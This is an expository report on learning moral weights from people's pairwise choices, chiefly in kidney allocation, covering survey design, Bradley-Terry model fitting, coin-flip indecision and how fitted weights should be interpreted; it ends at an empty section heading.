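# Learning Moral Weights from People's Choices: Eliciting Preferences over Simple and Complex Scenarios

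## What it means to learn moral weights from choices

A moral weight is a number that measures how much one consideration counts for or against an option in a moral choice. Researchers in AI ethics estimate these weights from people's answers to hypothetical cases, and they propose building the weights into systems that face similar choices. Much of the detailed work concerns kidney transplants. For example, researchers might ask people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant and has two dependents, while Patient B would gain twenty years and has no dependents.

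Choosing Patient A reveals a little about what a person values. Suppose each year of life is worth *y* points, each dependent is worth *d* points, and the points add up. Patient A then has 10*y* + 2*d* points and Patient B has 20*y*, so choosing A implies that *d* is greater than 5*y*, meaning that one dependent counts for more than five years of life. If the same person switches to B when B's gain rises to thirty years, *d* must be less than 10*y*. A few more questions would narrow the range further, but they could never determine the absolute values of *y* and *d*, because someone who gives 1 point to a year and 7 to a dependent makes exactly the same choices as someone who gives 10 and 70.

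*Features* are the described properties of an option, such as life-years and dependents. A patient's *score* is the sum of their weighted features. A *weighting rule* is any procedure that turns features into a choice or a ranking, and the simplest is to add them up. A *pairwise comparison* is a question that shows two options and asks which to choose. *Preference elicitation* means asking people structured questions to infer how they rank alternatives.

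Real respondents disagree about cases like this one. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to choose between a patient who would gain ten years and had an elderly dependent and one who would gain twenty years and had no dependents. The patients also differed in waiting time, body weight and the hours they could work afterwards. About 53 percent of the answers favoured the first patient and 47 percent the second.

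Charity evaluators such as GiveWell use "moral weights" differently, to mean the relative value of whole outcomes or of different kinds of beings. *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* presents a web tool for eliciting weights like these by asking users how many times more valuable one item is than another. The technique is similar, but a kidney researcher's weights apply to the features of an option.

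### From a survey to an allocation

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) covers every step from asking people questions to using their answers to make decisions. It deals with kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. An algorithm searches for the set of trades that produces the most transplants. Often several sets tie, and the standard algorithm picks among them arbitrarily.

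The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient an allocation policy morally should and should not consider. They kept the three most popular categories and turned them into age, drinking before diagnosis, and general health. Another 289 people then chose between patients in all 28 pairings of eight invented profiles. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each profile with a Bradley-Terry model, in which an option is more likely to be chosen the further its score exceeds the other's. The algorithm used the scores only to break ties, because nobody in the survey had said whether, for example, two patients with the best profile should come before three with the next best.

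Even as a tie-breaker, the weights had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the standard and weighted versions of the algorithm each found a match for about 62 percent of pairs. The standard version treated every profile alike, while the weighted version matched the best-scoring patients (aged 30, light drinkers, otherwise healthy) nearly twice as often as the worst-scoring (aged 70, heavy drinkers, with skin cancer in remission). Most of the difference was among pairs whose blood types made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their particular weights on real patients.

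Research on driverless cars, food banks and the replies of language models follows the same sequence: researchers collect comparisons, fit a model to them and then apply a decision rule. This approach relies on two unreliable assumptions, which Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. The first is that answers about single cases are enough to show how a person wants the whole rule to behave. The second is that people can always give a decisive answer.

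### Why designers want weights

A transplant surgeon told Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, 2021) about a call at three in the morning. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to decide which patient would get the kidney. He was half asleep and had no time to read the charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. A rule fitted to hundreds of his calmer judgments would rank the patients the same way at three in the morning as at noon. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want such a rule to advise the doctor, who would still make the decision but would have a reason to reconsider if the rule disagreed.

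Besides consistency, scale is a reason to automate moral decisions. The number of possible sets of trades in a kidney exchange grows exponentially with the size of the pool, so no committee can look through them all. Conitzer (2024) argues in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* that even a computer that only draws up a shortlist for people to choose from needs some moral criterion of its own to ensure that the list contains the best option, or even a good one. Conitzer also sees a gain in transparency, since people can inspect and test a policy set in advance, and nobody can bribe it. Human oversight can reduce this benefit, because each time officials overrule the system, they make its decisions less predictable. Conitzer suggests, as a possible compromise, that only a supermajority of human judges should be able to overrule it.

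Most working kidney exchanges already use weights, and according to Freedman and colleagues, a committee often sets them ad hoc, by a method outsiders cannot easily follow. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public, which pays for public hospitals, has some right to see its values represented. Eliciting weights from people is one way to do this, but it represents only those who answer. Freedman and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they acknowledge that a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

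Scores of this kind already set patients' priority for some organs in the United States. According to the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), every lung candidate receives a composite score for each organ offer, and the candidate with the highest score has the highest priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which designs American allocation policy, has been working on a similar score for kidneys, and OPTN (2022) reports an exercise in which community members ranked candidate attributes against each other. Hospitals may not follow a published score, however. In preliminary analyses in October 2025, HRSA found that allocations out of the official order had risen, and that the rise correlated with the introduction of the lung score.

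Lay people seem willing to accept help from such systems within limits. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about kidney allocation. Thirteen thought AI could be useful there, and seventeen wanted it used cautiously and with significant human oversight.

Fitting weights to choices is one way to build moral judgment into a machine. A top-down approach gives the system explicit principles or rules to apply. A bottom-up approach has it learn moral patterns from examples, choices or feedback; *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites Delphi, which learned from 1.7 million human annotations. A hybrid approach uses both stated principles and learned judgments, each determining part of the system's behaviour. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023),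 in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, treat the first two as ends of a continuum and find that most popular techniques cluster near the extremes. The kidney work falls somewhere in between, because people decide which features are admissible before any learning starts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call their version a hybrid but acknowledge that "supervised bottom-up" may be more accurate.

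### What makes a preference moral

The same arithmetic can be applied to choices that have nothing to do with morality. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports two experiments that used the same method, each with about 450 people. One group compared actions in everyday dilemmas by answering "Which action is more ethical or understandable?" The other compared films by answering "Which movie would you rather watch right now?"

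The film question is about what would please the person answering it. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) use "moral preference" to mean a view, intended to be impartial, about the right thing to do when an action could seriously harm others. Boerstler and colleagues count kidney choices as moral because the decision harms whoever goes without and because many people see moral significance in features such as past crimes. The survey also asked who *should* get the kidney, rather than who the participant *would* give it to.

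Experiments reviewed in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (Capraro and Perc, 2021) suggest that moral preferences are more than ordinary preferences mixed with concern for other people's welfare, at least where welfare means money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects; if the second player rejects, both get nothing. Responders are more likely to accept an offer of 2 out of 10 when the proposer's only alternative was to offer 0 than when the alternative was an even split. The money at stake is the same in both cases, so a preference over payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. In another game, a substantial share of people tell the truth even though a lie would benefit both players equally. Capraro and Perc conclude that people have a preference for following their own standards of right and wrong, in addition to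 their preferences about what anyone is paid.

Unlike those experiments, which involve participants' own money, a kidney survey gives participants no personal stake. Self-interest is therefore less likely to distort their answers, but they also give up nothing by choosing one answer over another.

People can also be wrong about moral questions by their own standards, which is hard to imagine with films. Most people agree that ignorance, confusion or favouritism should not drive a moral judgment, and someone who learns that favouritism drove theirs may well reject that judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore want a system to predict what people would choose without those distortions, which is considerably harder than recording what they chose.

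A scoring formula, usually called a "utility function" in economics and computer science, only ranks options, and its weights can attach to anything in the description. Despite the name, fitting one doesn't commit a researcher to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. In their first study, Boerstler and colleagues listed the patient's past serious crimes and drinking before diagnosis alongside the decades of life to be gained. A respondent who gives a patient lower priority because of a long-past crime may be thinking about what the patient deserves, whereas a utilitarian would care about the crime only for its consequences. The second study included years on the waiting list, and a weight on those years can express the view that it is fair to favour people who have waited longer. Keswani and colleagues make the same point about past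 misbehaviour.

The format has a different kind of limit because it scores each patient on that patient's own features. Someone who worries that the rule as a whole turns away too many people from one group cannot express this in any single case. Flanigan and Si are concerned with this gap.

### Three readings of a weight

Suppose the fitted rule gives a dependent seven times the points of a year of life. What is the seven a fact about?

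On the most modest reading, a learned moral weight is part of a summary that predicts choices. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), the psychologist Paul Hoffman had judges rate the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and then fitted a weighted sum to the ratings. For one judge, the sum correlated with the ratings at about 0.95, as closely as the judge's own consistency allowed. Hoffman warned that even perfect prediction would not reveal the mental process, because formulas that describe different steps can produce identical answers. He also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how important they thought each had been in their ratings. The points from the judge whom the formula fitted almost perfectly differed noticeably from the fitted weights, while those from a second judge, whom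 it fitted less well, agreed closely. Two judges are a tiny sample, but they show that a formula can fit a person's judgments well without matching the weights that person reports.

The weight can also be read, more ambitiously, as a description of how the person reasons. The seven would then mean that the person counts each patient's dependents and gives every one the same importance. For many people this is false. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) point to participants who considered only whether a patient had any dependents and ignored how many. A fixed weight per dependent may predict such a person's choices well on a survey where most patients have none or one, but predict wrongly for a patient with five. Ten of the twenty people Keswani and colleagues interviewed used thresholds or other non-linear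 rules of this sort. Trust is also a concern. One interviewee complained that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently, and a record of correct predictions does not obviously answer that worry.

On the strongest reading, the weight is a moral claim that a dependent *ought* to count for seven years of life. No amount of survey data can establish that. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that bottom-up learning can conflate "is" with "ought", and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg agree that a survey alone cannot show which features should decide who gets a kidney. They treat the judgments of informed, rational and impartial people as evidence of what is right, though evidence can mislead. They also doubt that moral considerations have simple weights at all, and make fun of the idea of subtracting four kilograms of fault from "five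 kilograms of dependents".

Freedman and colleagues' results show how easily one reading of a weight can be mistaken for another. Their best profile scored 1.00 and the runner-up 0.24. The gap reflects how reliably respondents picked the best profile. As the researchers note, it does not mean that saving a patient with that profile is more than four times as important as saving the runner-up. When they substituted nearly equal weights in the same order, the simulated allocations barely changed. That is reassuring if the weights are used only to break ties, which depends mostly on their order. An algorithm that traded one patient against several would depend on the ratio between weights, which would need a justification that the survey cannot provide.

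Official usage is already closer to the moral reading. In OPTN's *Continuous distribution of kidneys and pancreata update*, weights "reflect the relative importance or priority of each attribute" toward the goal of organ allocation. A patient who doesn't receive a kidney because of such a weight can reasonably ask why the attribute deserves that priority, and pointing out that most respondents chose that way only partly answers the question.

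## Designing scenarios and answer options

Respondents can choose only between the patients a researcher shows them, so a learned weight depends partly on decisions made before anyone answers. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* lists three that developers make: which features go to a vote, who votes and how to frame the question. Someone also has to set the values each feature can take, pair the options and decide which answers to accept.

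### Choosing the features

If a survey never mentions waiting time, the fitted rule will give it no weight, however much respondents care about it. No general method exists for working out which aspects of a situation matter morally. *Position* (2026) makes this point about tests of moral reasoning in AI systems, which cover only the features their designers anticipated, and surveys of people have the same limitation. Freedman and colleagues reduced it by using a preliminary poll to choose the features, but they kept only the most popular ones, so the comparisons left out any concern that only a minority held.

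Leaving out one feature can also change what another one means. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan et al., 2020) described each kidney patient by age, weekly alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Respondents generally favoured younger patients. They may have valued youth itself or assumed that a younger patient would get more years out of the kidney, and the weight on age does not show which. Drinking is ambiguous in the same way, since a respondent might hold it against the patient or just expect the transplant to fail. Stating how many years each patient would gain removes much of this ambiguity, but it gives respondents another number to read.

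Even labeling a feature involves a judgment. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses "ontological flattening" to mean turning contested, situation-dependent meanings into a narrow technical category that people then treat as neutral. The label "dependents" is a small example, since it covers both the elderly dependent in Boerstler and colleagues' case and the young ones McElfresh and colleagues specified. A survey that only counts dependents also gives a newborn and a seventeen-year-old the same importance.

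### From one trade-off to many features

The simplest kidney question varies one feature. For example, Patient A would gain ten years of life, Patient B would gain twenty, and they are otherwise alike. The answer shows whether more years count in a patient's favour, but not how much.

Giving Patient A two dependents brings back the trade-off from the report's first example, where choosing A implies 2*d* > 10*y*. The case is still easy to read, and its meaning is fairly clear.

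Now suppose B has also waited five years longer than A, and each year of waiting is worth *w* points. Choosing A implies 2*d* > 10*y* + 5*w*, which is a stronger condition than before. Choosing B is less informative, because the respondent may have cared about the extra years of life, the longer wait or both. To find out which, the researcher needs more questions that vary the two features separately. But including waiting time lets the survey measure how it trades off against the other features, and makes the case more like one a hospital would face.

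If the scenario also says that A used to drink heavily and that B committed a serious crime twenty years ago, the respondent has ten facts to take in, some favoring A and others favoring B. Keswani and colleagues note that a kidney choice can become a real dilemma in this way. Some people will skip facts. A low weight on drinking could then mean that respondents thought it was irrelevant or that they didn't read about it. Harder cases can also produce less stable answers.

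The number of possible questions also grows quickly as features are added. If each feature has three possible values, two features make 9 patients and 36 pairs, while five features make 243 patients and 29,403 pairs. Respondents can answer only a tiny fraction of those 29,403, so a model has to predict nearly all the answers. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), for example, uses ten short scenarios about an AI assistant, and its instructions allow 30 to 60 seconds for each. Participants then see the same scenarios again in a different order so that the researchers can measure consistency.

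### Setting values and pairing patients

Real patients' features tend to go together, which makes it hard to tell how much each one matters to respondents. If every patient with a dependent in a survey also gains ten more years than every patient without one, respondents who pick the patient with the dependent reveal only that *d* + 10*y* is positive. They might care only about dependents or only about years, and more questions of this kind would not show which.

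Drawing each feature's value at random, independently of the others, lets researchers separate the effect of one feature from the effects of the rest. Patients with dependents will then have, on average, the same age, drinking history and life-years as patients without dependents. If respondents choose patients with dependents more often, the dependents must be the reason. This holds even if respondents don't decide by adding up points for each feature.

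Drawing each attribute independently can produce implausible cases, such as a 75-year-old who would gain forty years of life or an 80-year-old with three small children. Some respondents will take these descriptions literally, while others will reinterpret them, perhaps by deciding that the children are grandchildren, and the researcher can't tell which respondents did which. Excluding such combinations makes the cases more believable but brings back some of the correlation between attributes that randomising removed.

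Random pairing also wastes some questions. With three features, each equally likely to favour either patient, one patient will be better on all three in a quarter of pairs, and those answers provide little information about trade-offs. With six features, this happens in only about 3 percent of pairs, so nearly every question involves a conflict. The range of values also affects how important a feature appears. Drinking will look unimportant if the patients never differ by more than one drink a week, but may look decisive if they differ by forty.

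MIT's Moral Machine, whose results appeared in 2018, showed website visitors randomly varied dilemmas in which a driverless car had to harm one group or another, and asked them to choose what the car should do. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) reports that it collected nearly 40 million comparisons. According to *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), the researchers estimated the causal effect of each randomly selected feature without assuming a particular scoring formula. Each effect is an average over the cases in the survey. If age matters more when the groups are small, for instance, the estimated effect of age depends on how many small groups the designers included.

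*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the data to represent each of 137 countries by weights on 24 features, in order to simulate votes on policies.

### Who answers

The Moral Machine took responses from whoever visited its website. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) instead set quotas by sex, age and ethnicity so that their 1,002 participants roughly matched the adult population of the United States. Quotas correct imbalances in the traits that researchers measure, but the sample still leaves out people who never sign up for online surveys.

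*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) provisionally labels the most popular answer to each dilemma "the human preference". That label is broad for a sample of 31 people, all aged 19 to 34 and 24 of them women.

Designers can also cheat by choosing who votes. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that designers can rig the process to get the results they want while appearing to defer to society, as authoritarians do with sham elections. It also counts the women's suffrage movement as a manipulation, though a good one, because it changed who could vote. Keeping the existing electorate therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, argues more generally that every technical choice in learning from preferences is also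 a choice about fairness, whether or not designers make it consciously.

### Wording the question

Human moral judgments shift with the order of scenarios and the wording of the questions, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work. Estimates of the size of the effect can be unreliable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts, each pair differing only in surface wording. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Only two participants (about 13 percent) shifted by 15 points or more, so they probably account for much of the average.

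Wording can also make one option the default. A survey might say that a kidney will go to Patient A unless the respondent redirects it to B, and people who dislike intervening would then favour A for reasons unrelated to A's features. *OMIT the Action* (2026) describes a way to detect this and applies it to language models. In one version of a scenario, a friend waits for instructions before killing an injured deer to end its suffering. In the mirror version, the friend is about to kill the deer and the question is whether to stop him. The two possible outcomes stay the same, but doing nothing now leads to the opposite one. Kidney surveys mostly avoid this problem because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, they usually compare two actions rather than an action with inaction.

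Most kidney surveys are vaguer about who is making the decision. Chen and Xie tested whether this matters, using a scenario in which four miners on a runaway mine train will die unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Each participant read one of four versions and answered two yes-or-no questions: is it permissible to divert the train, and should it happen?

| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should divert |
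|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that company engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the plain robot similarly, with no statistically significant difference on either what *should* happen or what was permissible. Support was lower when the description mentioned the engineers, but the evidence for this is uneven. On what should happen, both engineer versions differed significantly from the plain robot but not from the repairman. On permissibility, the programmed robot differed significantly from both the repairman and the plain robot, while the results for the engineers themselves were borderline. A clear majority favoured diverting the train in every version.

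Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot to sacrifice one person turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and people may object to the policy more than to the single act. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Participants' written comments gave some support to the second explanation, since 12.4 percent of those who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency.

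A survey question such as "Who should get the kidney?" leaves open whether a surgeon, a committee or an algorithm is deciding. If the answers will set an algorithm's rule, the mine-train results suggest telling respondents that an algorithm will decide. Those results don't show how much the answers would change, because giving a kidney to a patient is unlike steering a train into someone. Chen and Xie cite a closer case, a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources, in which people more often wanted AI agents than human agents to put fairness ahead of total welfare. A weight on life-years estimated from a question about doctors may therefore be higher than people would want an algorithm to use.

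Asking people what is permissible rather than what should be done can also change which side a survey records them on. Of the 333 participants who called diverting the train impermissible, 89 still said that it should happen.

### Forced choices and the option to decline

The Moral Machine required people to pick one of two outcomes. Critics object that this made people rank lives by traits they might have refused to use. For example, someone who thinks a car should ignore age could not say so when choosing between a child and a pensioner. The results also conflicted with guidelines from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, which rule out distinctions based on personal features such as age. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* treats this conflict as a strong reason to ask the public about policy, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the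 forced-choice format.

Defenders of forced choice reply that a car about to crash has to go somewhere, and a hospital with one kidney cannot give it to two people, so it is useful to know what people would pick if they had to. They add that respondents who are indifferent to a trait such as age can choose on other grounds, or at random, and the trait will then show little effect. Researchers can also run such surveys without claiming to settle what is right. Chen and Xie say that this kind of data cannot establish moral truths but can help identify considerations that designers should take into account.

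McElfresh and colleagues found evidence against the second reply's assumption that people answer at random when they don't think a trait should decide the matter. In their example, two kidney patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly favoured the patient who drank less when they had to choose, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced answers would give the two patients very different scores because the answers were nearly unanimous. It would thus penalise a single weekly drink that most people thought too trivial to decide the case.

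In a pilot study, McElfresh and colleagues put 15 kidney questions to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and did so in 30 percent of their answers. The study tested two common ways of handling coin flips. Discarding them gives the more popular patient 89 percent of the remaining votes, and counting each as half a vote for each patient gives 77 percent. In the forced group the figure was 83 percent, which differed significantly from both. If the groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when forced. They had a preference but apparently did not want it to decide who received the kidney. The same patients still won by a wide margin overall, so offering the coin changed the strength of the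 apparent preference more than its direction.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues gave 132 people in each group 40 random pairs and compared several models of why people decline to choose. Each model assigns a score to all three responses (A, B and the coin), and a response becomes more likely as its score rises relative to the others. In the simplest model, the score for choosing A is A's points minus B's, the score for choosing B is the reverse, and the coin has a fixed score. The probability of each response is proportional to *e* raised to its score. With a coin score of 1, a person would pick the coin 58 percent of the time when the patients are tied, but only 27 percent of the time when A is 2 points ahead.

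In the other models, people flip the coin for different reasons. The researchers assumed that people in the forced group who wanted to flip either reconsidered until they had a preference or picked at random. They left out 26 people who had the coin option but never used it.

| Model | When a person wants to flip a coin | Best fit, coin allowed (106 people) | Best fit, forced choice (132 people) |
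|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | The patients' scores are close | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | The patients' scores are far apart | 11 | 31 |
| Both undesirable | Both scores are low | 8 | 1 |
| Both desirable | Both scores are high | 22 | 1 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard choice model | No special reason | 5 | 4 |
| Random choice | At random | 1 | 6 |
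| Neural network | No stated reason | 30 | 61 |

No single explanation for flipping the coin fits everyone. The conflict model did worst of the five, so few people seem to have flipped whenever the features favoured different patients. Surprisingly, the large-difference model did well, even though it implies that people hesitate most when they strongly favour one patient. McElfresh and colleagues had included it only for completeness. Each model had just 20 answers per person to learn from, and the differences in accuracy were small. With the coin available, the small-difference model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 43 percent, compared with 41 percent for the standard model. These results are stronger evidence that people flip for different reasons than evidence of why any particular person does. In both groups, the fitted weights favoured patients who were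 younger, drank less and had more dependents.

The coin is an ambiguous answer. Someone may choose it because they can't decide, because they don't want to be responsible, or because they think a lottery is the fair way to allocate a kidney. The last reason is a moral view, and treating it as hesitation would misrepresent it. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a survey on humanitarian aid that offers more options. Where the scenario permits, participants can split the budget between candidates or refuse all of them, and they can skip a question if they give a reason. The survey also records how long they took and how confident they were. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* adds a compromise and a way of reframing the problem to each dilemma, though neither splitting nor compromise helps much when there is only one kidney to allocate.

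Flanigan and Si distinguish two states that can both lead a person to choose by coin flip. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers is in *conflict*, because strong priorities support each side, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag is *indifferent*, because nothing important supports either. Flanigan and Si simulated respondents who resolved their indecision in ways that violated the learning program's assumptions, such as always deferring to one favourite feature or answering at random. Accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others.

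The program needed considerably fewer questions when the artificial respondents could report indecision, even if they could not say whether they were in conflict or indifferent. The kidney case suggests why. If a respondent chooses the patient with two dependents over the one who would gain ten more years, the choice shows only that *d* is greater than 5*y*. If the respondent instead reports being torn, and this means that the two sides are about equal, then *d* must be close to 5*y*, which bounds it from both above and below.

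That inference depends on knowing what people mean when they decline to choose. Flanigan and Si's artificial respondents reported indecision according to rules that the program could model. McElfresh and colleagues' participants flipped coins for various reasons, so a program that treated every flip as a near-tie would learn the wrong weights from some of them. Asking for a reason would help, but it would make the survey longer.

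## Fitting weights to answers

Researchers usually infer a person's moral weights from their choices, because people often can't state the weights precisely. In their kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues showed participants five descriptions of how a person might decide, and many picked the one about giving each feature a weight and adding up. But when asked about the weights, these participants could give only relative ones, not precise numbers.

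Adding up points can't by itself account for inconsistent answers. If one dependent were worth exactly five life-years to someone, that person would answer a given question the same way every time, but real respondents don't. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this inconsistency by converting the difference between two options' scores into the probability that a respondent chooses one over the other.

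### From scores to probabilities

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. In its original form every item has a score of its own, like a chess player's rating. The linear version builds the score from features:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

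P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Here exp(*z*) means *e* raised to the power *z*. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and the probability approaches 100 percent as A's score rises further above the other.

The formula follows from a simple story about error. Suppose that each time a person looks at a patient, they perceive the patient's score plus a random error, which might come from a misreading or a passing mood, and then choose whichever patient seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance that A seems better is exactly the expression above. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, describe this version for preference surveys. Rearranging it gives

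ln(P / (1 − P)) = score of A − score of B

so a weight is the amount that one more unit of a feature adds to the logarithm of the odds. Statisticians call this logistic regression, applied to the differences between two patients.

For example, with a weight of 0.10 per life-year and 0.50 per dependent, one dependent counts as much as five life-years. If Patient A would gain 10 more years than Patient B, and B has 3 more dependents, A's score minus B's is 10 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.50 = −0.5. The probability of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38 percent.

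Developers of language models use the same formula to learn from people's comparisons of chatbot replies. Fang and colleagues explain that these developers compute the score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum.

### Finding the best weights

Fitting starts from people's answers and works back to the weights. Suppose 100 people answer the question above and 38 choose A. The logarithm of 38/62 is about −0.49, so if *y* is the weight on a life-year and *d* the weight on a dependent, 10*y* − 3*d* = −0.49. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation, so we need a second question. Suppose B now has only one more dependent than A, and 62 of the 100 people choose A. Then 10*y* − *d* = 0.49. Subtracting one equation from the other gives *d* = 0.49 and *y* = 0.098, very close to the weights we started with.

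When there are more questions than weights, the equations usually conflict. Freedman and colleagues give an example with three patients, *a*, *b* and *c*. Of 100 people asked about each pair, 63 prefer *a* to *b*, 72 prefer *a* to *c* and 58 prefer *b* to *c*. No three scores reproduce all of these figures, and the best-fitting scores predict 64, 71 and 59.

"Best-fitting" normally means maximum likelihood. For any candidate weights, the model assigns a probability to each answer that people actually gave. Multiplying these together gives the probability of the whole set of answers, and the method picks the weights that make it largest. In practice, computers add logarithms instead of multiplying:

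log-likelihood = sum over all answers of ln P(chosen patient over rejected patient)

Earlier proofs, summarised in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), show that this method recovers the true weights if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes and there is enough suitable data.

A single respondent rarely supplies enough data to fit the weights. If someone sees ten pairs of patients that differ only by one dependent and always picks the patient with the extra dependent, a weight of 1 gives each answer a probability of 73 percent, and a weight of 5 gives each more than 99 percent. The probability keeps rising as the weight increases, so no finite weight fits best.

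The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. The computer then maximises

log-likelihood − λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where the researcher chooses λ. With λ at 0.5, the weight on a dependent in this example comes out at about 1.6. With λ at 0.05 it comes out at 3.4, from the same ten answers. Li and Xu make the general point that when answers are this one-sided, the strength of the penalty largely determines the size of the estimate. A Bayesian prior, which states how plausible each weight was before anyone answered, has the same effect. The squared penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. In the example, the respondent's answers show that dependents count in a patient's favour, but the researcher has mostly decided how much.

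### What the size of a weight means

If both weights in the running example double, to 0.20 per life-year and 1.00 per dependent, a dependent is still worth five life-years and every patient keeps the same rank. But A's score is now 1.0 below B's, so the chance of choosing A falls from 38 to about 27 percent.

Halving the typical error has the same effect on choices as doubling every weight. Researchers can therefore infer from choices only how large the weights are relative to the errors, so they conventionally fix the size of the errors at 1 and scale the weights to match. As a result, the size of a weight depends on both how much the feature matters to people and how consistently they answer. If surgeons' weights came out twice as large as the public's on every feature, the simplest explanation would be that the surgeons answered more consistently. *Experimental measurement of preferences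 in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* derives this for individuals, showing that a person's consistency scales all of that person's weights up or down together.

Ratios avoid the problem because the common factor cancels. Economists who study travel choices routinely divide the weight on time by the weight on cost to find what people would pay to save a minute. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that a model can also estimate such ratios directly, and that any feature can serve as the unit. The same kidney score can be written as 0.10 × (life-years + 5 × dependents), which shows that one dependent counts as much as 5 life-years. Ratios become unreliable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. If someone's weight on a dependent is 0.50 and their weight on a life-year is 0.01, give or take 0.01, a dependent could be worth anywhere from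 25 life-years to infinitely many.

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 3 points to every patient's score doesn't change how any two patients compare, so we can't tell from these surveys whether two low-scoring patients should come before one high-scoring patient.

Weights of 0.50 per dependent and 0.10 per life-year don't show that dependents matter more, because the size of a weight depends on the unit. If the survey had counted decades instead of years, the weight would have been 1.00 per decade and every prediction would have stayed the same. To compare features, researchers often multiply each weight by the full range of the feature. *Comparing patients' and other stakeholders' preferences for outcomes of integrated care*, a survey in eight European countries, measured importance this way, from the worst level to the best. If kidney patients gain between 1 and 30 years and have between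 0 and 3 dependents, the full range is worth 2.9 points for years and 1.5 for dependents, so life-years account for about two-thirds of the total. If the patients gain only between 5 and 10 years, the life-years share drops to a quarter, even though people's values are the same.

Correlated features cause a worse problem. In the survey described earlier, a dependent always comes with ten more years of life, and respondents with the weights in the running example choose as if the two together were worth 1.5 points. Weights of 0.15 per year and zero per dependent fit their answers equally well, as do weights of zero per year and 1.5 per dependent. For two new patients who differ only by one dependent, the true weights predict that 62 percent of answers will favour the patient with the dependent, while the first alternative predicts 50 percent and the second 82 percent.

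A light penalty produces a single answer, but that answer depends on the units. The penalty for reaching 1.5 points is smallest when nearly all the weight is on the feature with the bigger numbers, which here means about 0.149 per year and 0.015 per dependent. A dependent is then worth a tenth of a life-year. If the gain is measured in decades instead, the same procedure splits the 1.5 points evenly between a decade and a dependent, which makes a dependent worth ten life-years. Many researchers put all features on a common scale before fitting, which stops the result from depending on units but doesn't supply the information missing from the survey.

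### Eight kidney patients

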